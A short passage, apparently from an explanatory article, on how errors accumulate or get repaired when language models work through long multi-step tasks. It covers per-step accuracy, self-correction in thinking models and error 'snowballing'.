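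Their stronger point is that models can notice and repair mistakes, which the pessimistic argument rules out by assumption. The results for thinking models support this. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six. Even without repair, a small gain in accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9 per cent it has the same chance of completing 693.

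Snowballing is compatible with this more hopeful view. Arbuzov and colleagues expect most errors to be harmless, but they also expect a wrong important token to make the text after it consistent with the mistake. A long answer may then contain few independent errors and still be wrong from the first one onwards.
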